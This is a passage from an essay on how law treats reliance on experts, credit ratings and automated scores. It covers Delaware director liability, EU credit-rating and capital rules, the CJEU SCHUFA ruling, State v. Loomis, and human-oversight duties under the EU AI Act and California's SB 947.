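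Directors do not have to reach an expert's view themselves. Suppose the river town were a Delaware company whose board spent £1m on barriers because a hydrologist put the probability of a flood at 10%. If shareholders sued, the court would examine how the board chose the hydrologist and whether it had reason to doubt her. The directors would not have to defend the 10% on hydrological grounds. The section therefore comes close to the view that a trusted expert's probability can justify a choice, though it governs only directors' liability.

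The defence failed in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and on the finance chief's remark that $55 was at the low end of the fair range. Delaware's Supreme Court held that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that neither the talk nor the remark did. Nobody had valued the company. The $55 had begun as an assumption in a calculation of whether a buyer could finance the purchase. The court found the directors grossly negligent, although $55 was nearly 50% above the market price.

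The directors trusted their chief executive, but that trust was not enough to justify relying on the $55 figure. Like the council's 8%, the figure came from a calculation that nobody had used to reach a judgement on the question at hand.

Courts now seldom hold directors liable for such carelessness. According to the State of Delaware, courts intervene only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do. A company's charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for a lack of care, though not for disloyalty.

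A director with a personal interest in the outcome has a weaker defence when she relies on an expert, because she has a motive to choose one who will approve. In *Valeant v. Jerney* (2007), a Delaware court made a former company president repay a $3m bonus, although the board had consulted pay specialists. The court treated their advice as relevant to whether the bonus was fair, but not decisive. Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) that the section should also protect interested directors who rely on an expert reasonably and in good faith. That condition would exclude the worst cases, but a court would still have to work out why the director chose the expert.

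Sometimes the expert is at fault. In the *Rural Metro* case (2014), a bank advised an ambulance company's board on a sale while hoping to earn fees from the buyer. The court held the bank liable for its part in the directors' failures. The decision did not depend on section 141(e), but the law firm Skadden (2014) warned that one of its footnotes exposed a gap in the section's protection, even for conscientious directors.

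It is unclear how far directors may rely on a computer-generated number that no expert has examined. The section covers company records, and reports from officers, employees, board committees and any "other person" with the relevant expertise. A parallel section on dividends uses the same wording, according to FindLaw's text, current in January 2026. A program is not a person in the ordinary legal sense, so a board that wants to use a model's output would be safer if a qualified officer or adviser examined it and presented it in their own report.

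### Banks that rely on ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 crisis, many institutions bought securities backed by risky American mortgages because agencies had given them the top grade, AAA. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the agencies had later cut to "junk" more than 90% of the AAA ratings on such securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

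Relying on ratings can also create what regulators call a cliff effect, in which a small change in a rating agency's opinion leads to a crisis. Suppose 50 pension funds each hold £20m of a company's bonds, and each fund's rules forbid holding bonds below a certain grade. An agency raises its estimate of the yearly risk of default from 0.4% to 0.6%, which moves the bonds just below that grade. The funds must then sell £1bn of bonds at about the same time, and the price may collapse even though the company is only slightly riskier.

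In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, issued principles to reduce reliance on credit ratings. According to the European Commission's summary (2011), governments should remove ratings from their laws where suitable alternatives exist, and investors should make their own credit assessments. *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) added a duty of this kind to EU law. Its Article 5a (ESMA, online rulebook) requires banks, insurers and certain other institutions to assess credit risk themselves and forbids them to "solely or mechanistically rely" on ratings.

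The institutions may still read ratings and agree with them. The European Supervisory Authorities (2014) published a definition of sole or mechanistic reliance and identified provisions in their own guidelines that needed revision. In essence, reliance is mechanistic if a rule tied to a rating determines the outcome and leaves the institution no discretion.

This rule can be justified even if agencies judge credit better than banks do. Suppose an agency is wrong about 5% of bonds, while each of the 50 funds would be wrong about 10% on its own. Any one fund would do better to follow the agency, but if they all do, they will all be wrong about the same one bond in 20. If they judge independently, on average five funds will be wrong about any given bond, and the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion. A regulator who fears a general collapse can reasonably prefer independent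 judgment.

The theory of deference does not cover this reason, because the theory concerns what a single decision-maker should expect from an expert. The reason is also weaker in practice than in the example, because banks use similar data and methods, so their errors are correlated. Before 2008, many banks' own models were wrong in the same direction as the ratings.

The EU's standard method for calculating how much capital a bank needs still uses ratings, although the regulation's sixth recital set the aim of deleting every reference to ratings for regulatory purposes by 2020, provided that appropriate alternatives existed. In 2010, the US Congress ordered federal agencies to remove such references from their own rules.

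### The use test

Large banks can apply for permission to calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of the probability that borrowers will default. A lower estimate usually means the bank needs less capital, so the bank has a motive to give its supervisor an estimate that is too low.

The "use test" is meant to prevent this. Under Article 144 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, the estimates that a bank uses for its capital must also play an essential role in how it approves loans, manages risk and allocates capital internally. Suppose a bank has lent £100m and expects to lose 45% of whatever a defaulting borrower owes. It tells its supervisor that 1% of the loans will default this year, which implies a loss of £0.45m. But it sets its interest rates to cover a default rate of 3%, or a loss of £1.35m. The supervisor then has good reason to doubt that the bank believes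 its 1% estimate.

Of all these rules, the use test comes closest to a legal requirement of ownership. It is like asking whether a scientist would bet on the probability he reports, since a bank that lends on its estimate stakes its own money on it. The estimate a bank uses for lending can still differ from the one it uses to calculate its capital. The test comes from the international Basel II rules, which allow a bank to price a ten-year loan on the risk over ten years and calculate its capital from the risk over one year, as long as it documents the difference.

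A bank can use its own estimates in good faith and still lend too much because its model is too optimistic. The EU is therefore phasing in a floor, so that by 2030 a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard methods give.

### When producing a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in a case about credit scores.

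In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. It told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the contract decisions.

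The court rejected that division of roles and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's application when the score is too low, so the score significantly affected her.

A narrower reading would have left borrowers without protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

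Under the ruling, an agency may produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. If the agency relies on contract or consent, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

The test oddly makes the agency's legal position depend on what its clients do. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. At one bank, software rejects them. At the other, an officer studies each file and agrees with 98 of the scores because they are reliable. Since the agency's conduct and the refusal rates are the same in both cases, a court could tell the banks apart only by finding out how the officer reached her conclusions.

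The ruling shows that a probability that nobody holds can decide a person's application. If a bank always follows the score, the agency cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that the score is only a probability. Article 22 concerns personal data, so it would not apply to the council's flood model, but a council that automatically followed the model would be in much the same position as the bank.

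In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The company might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with a slightly higher income. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against her right to an explanation.

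Such an explanation lets the applicant correct a wrong income or challenge an irrelevant factor, but it does not show how accurate such scores have been.

The European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception must show that the automated decision is necessary. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful just because a company had designed its service around it.

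EU governments agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position. Until the two sides adopt a common text, the existing Article 22 still applies.

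### A score in a sentencing decision

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that scores an offender's risk of committing another crime. The trial judge had mentioned a high-risk score when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret, and that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, not on statistics about other people.

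The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who considers a score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, which the trial judge had said he would have imposed without the score.

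That statement is hard to check, even for the judge who makes it. Suppose he had a five-year sentence in mind, saw the score and settled on six years. He could sincerely list reasons for six years without knowing that the score had influenced him.

A judge's other reasons for a sentence may overlap with the score. If an offender's long criminal record raises his score and the judge also cites it as an independent reason for a long sentence, the judge counts the record twice. The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as separate from their own made a similar mistake. A judge who wants independent support has to find something the program did not use, which is difficult when the formula is secret.

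### A person with the power to overrule

The EU's AI Act goes further than *Loomis* by specifying what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, hiring and court decisions. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware that they may trust the output too much, and interpret it correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

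These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act first. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the amendment's adoption to 29 June 2026. The amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reported that the Parliament and the governments both supported these dates by the spring.

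Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires only that a person be able to overrule the system, so she does not have to form her own view of every case. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With these systems, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Under the text of California's new law in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee by relying solely on an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, a year after he vetoed a broader version, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

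National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads time cards and flags an employee for frequent absence. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that he was on legally protected leave, a fact the program lacked. The employer therefore cannot dismiss him on the basis of the flag.

But the law does not require her to look in the file. She may corroborate the decision with the data the program used, and the time cards will show the same absences. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required an independent investigation. The final text dropped that phrase, which was the clearest requirement for a separate judgement.

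The law may also be hard to enforce. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that it does not define "primarily relies" and gives employees no separate right to sue under it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review takes four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240, so the penalty alone makes the review worthwhile only if the employer has more than a 48% chance of having to pay it. Courts can also award legal fees and punitive damages, which may matter more to a large employer. But once enforcers show that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

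### What a signature can satisfy

Each of these rules could improve decisions if people applied it conscientiously, but someone who only wanted to satisfy the wording could often do so with much less effort.

| Rule | Main requirement | How someone might comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, section 141(e) | A carefully chosen expert | Hire a famous firm and record its advice in the minutes |
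| EU, Article 5a | An independent judgement of credit risk | Write a short assessment that always ends at the agency's rating |
| EU use test | Estimates that guide the bank's own business | Put the estimate in every loan file but decide on other grounds |
| *State v. Loomis* | Independent reasons for a sentence | Add a standard paragraph about other factors |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person able to overrule the system | Appoint someone who has a minute for each case |
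| California, SB 947 | A person who corroborates the output | Compare the output with the data that produced it |

Some of these tactics should fail. A supervisor who sees that a bank's assessments always match the ratings can ask how the bank reached its assessments, and an overseer who has one minute per case arguably lacks real authority. But establishing whether anyone exercised judgement requires an inspection, because the documents look the same either way.

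European regulators warned in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that a company cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

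Counting how often a reviewer overrules the system does not show whether she is exercising judgement. If she has approved 1,000 scores and rejected none, the scores may all have been sound, or she may never have looked. An employer or regulator could find out by adding 20 files with serious, deliberate errors, in a trial where nobody would act on the results. A reviewer with an even chance of noticing each error would miss all 20 only about once in a million trials. None of these rules explicitly requires such a test, but it would take little effort and provide much better evidence of real judgement than her signature.
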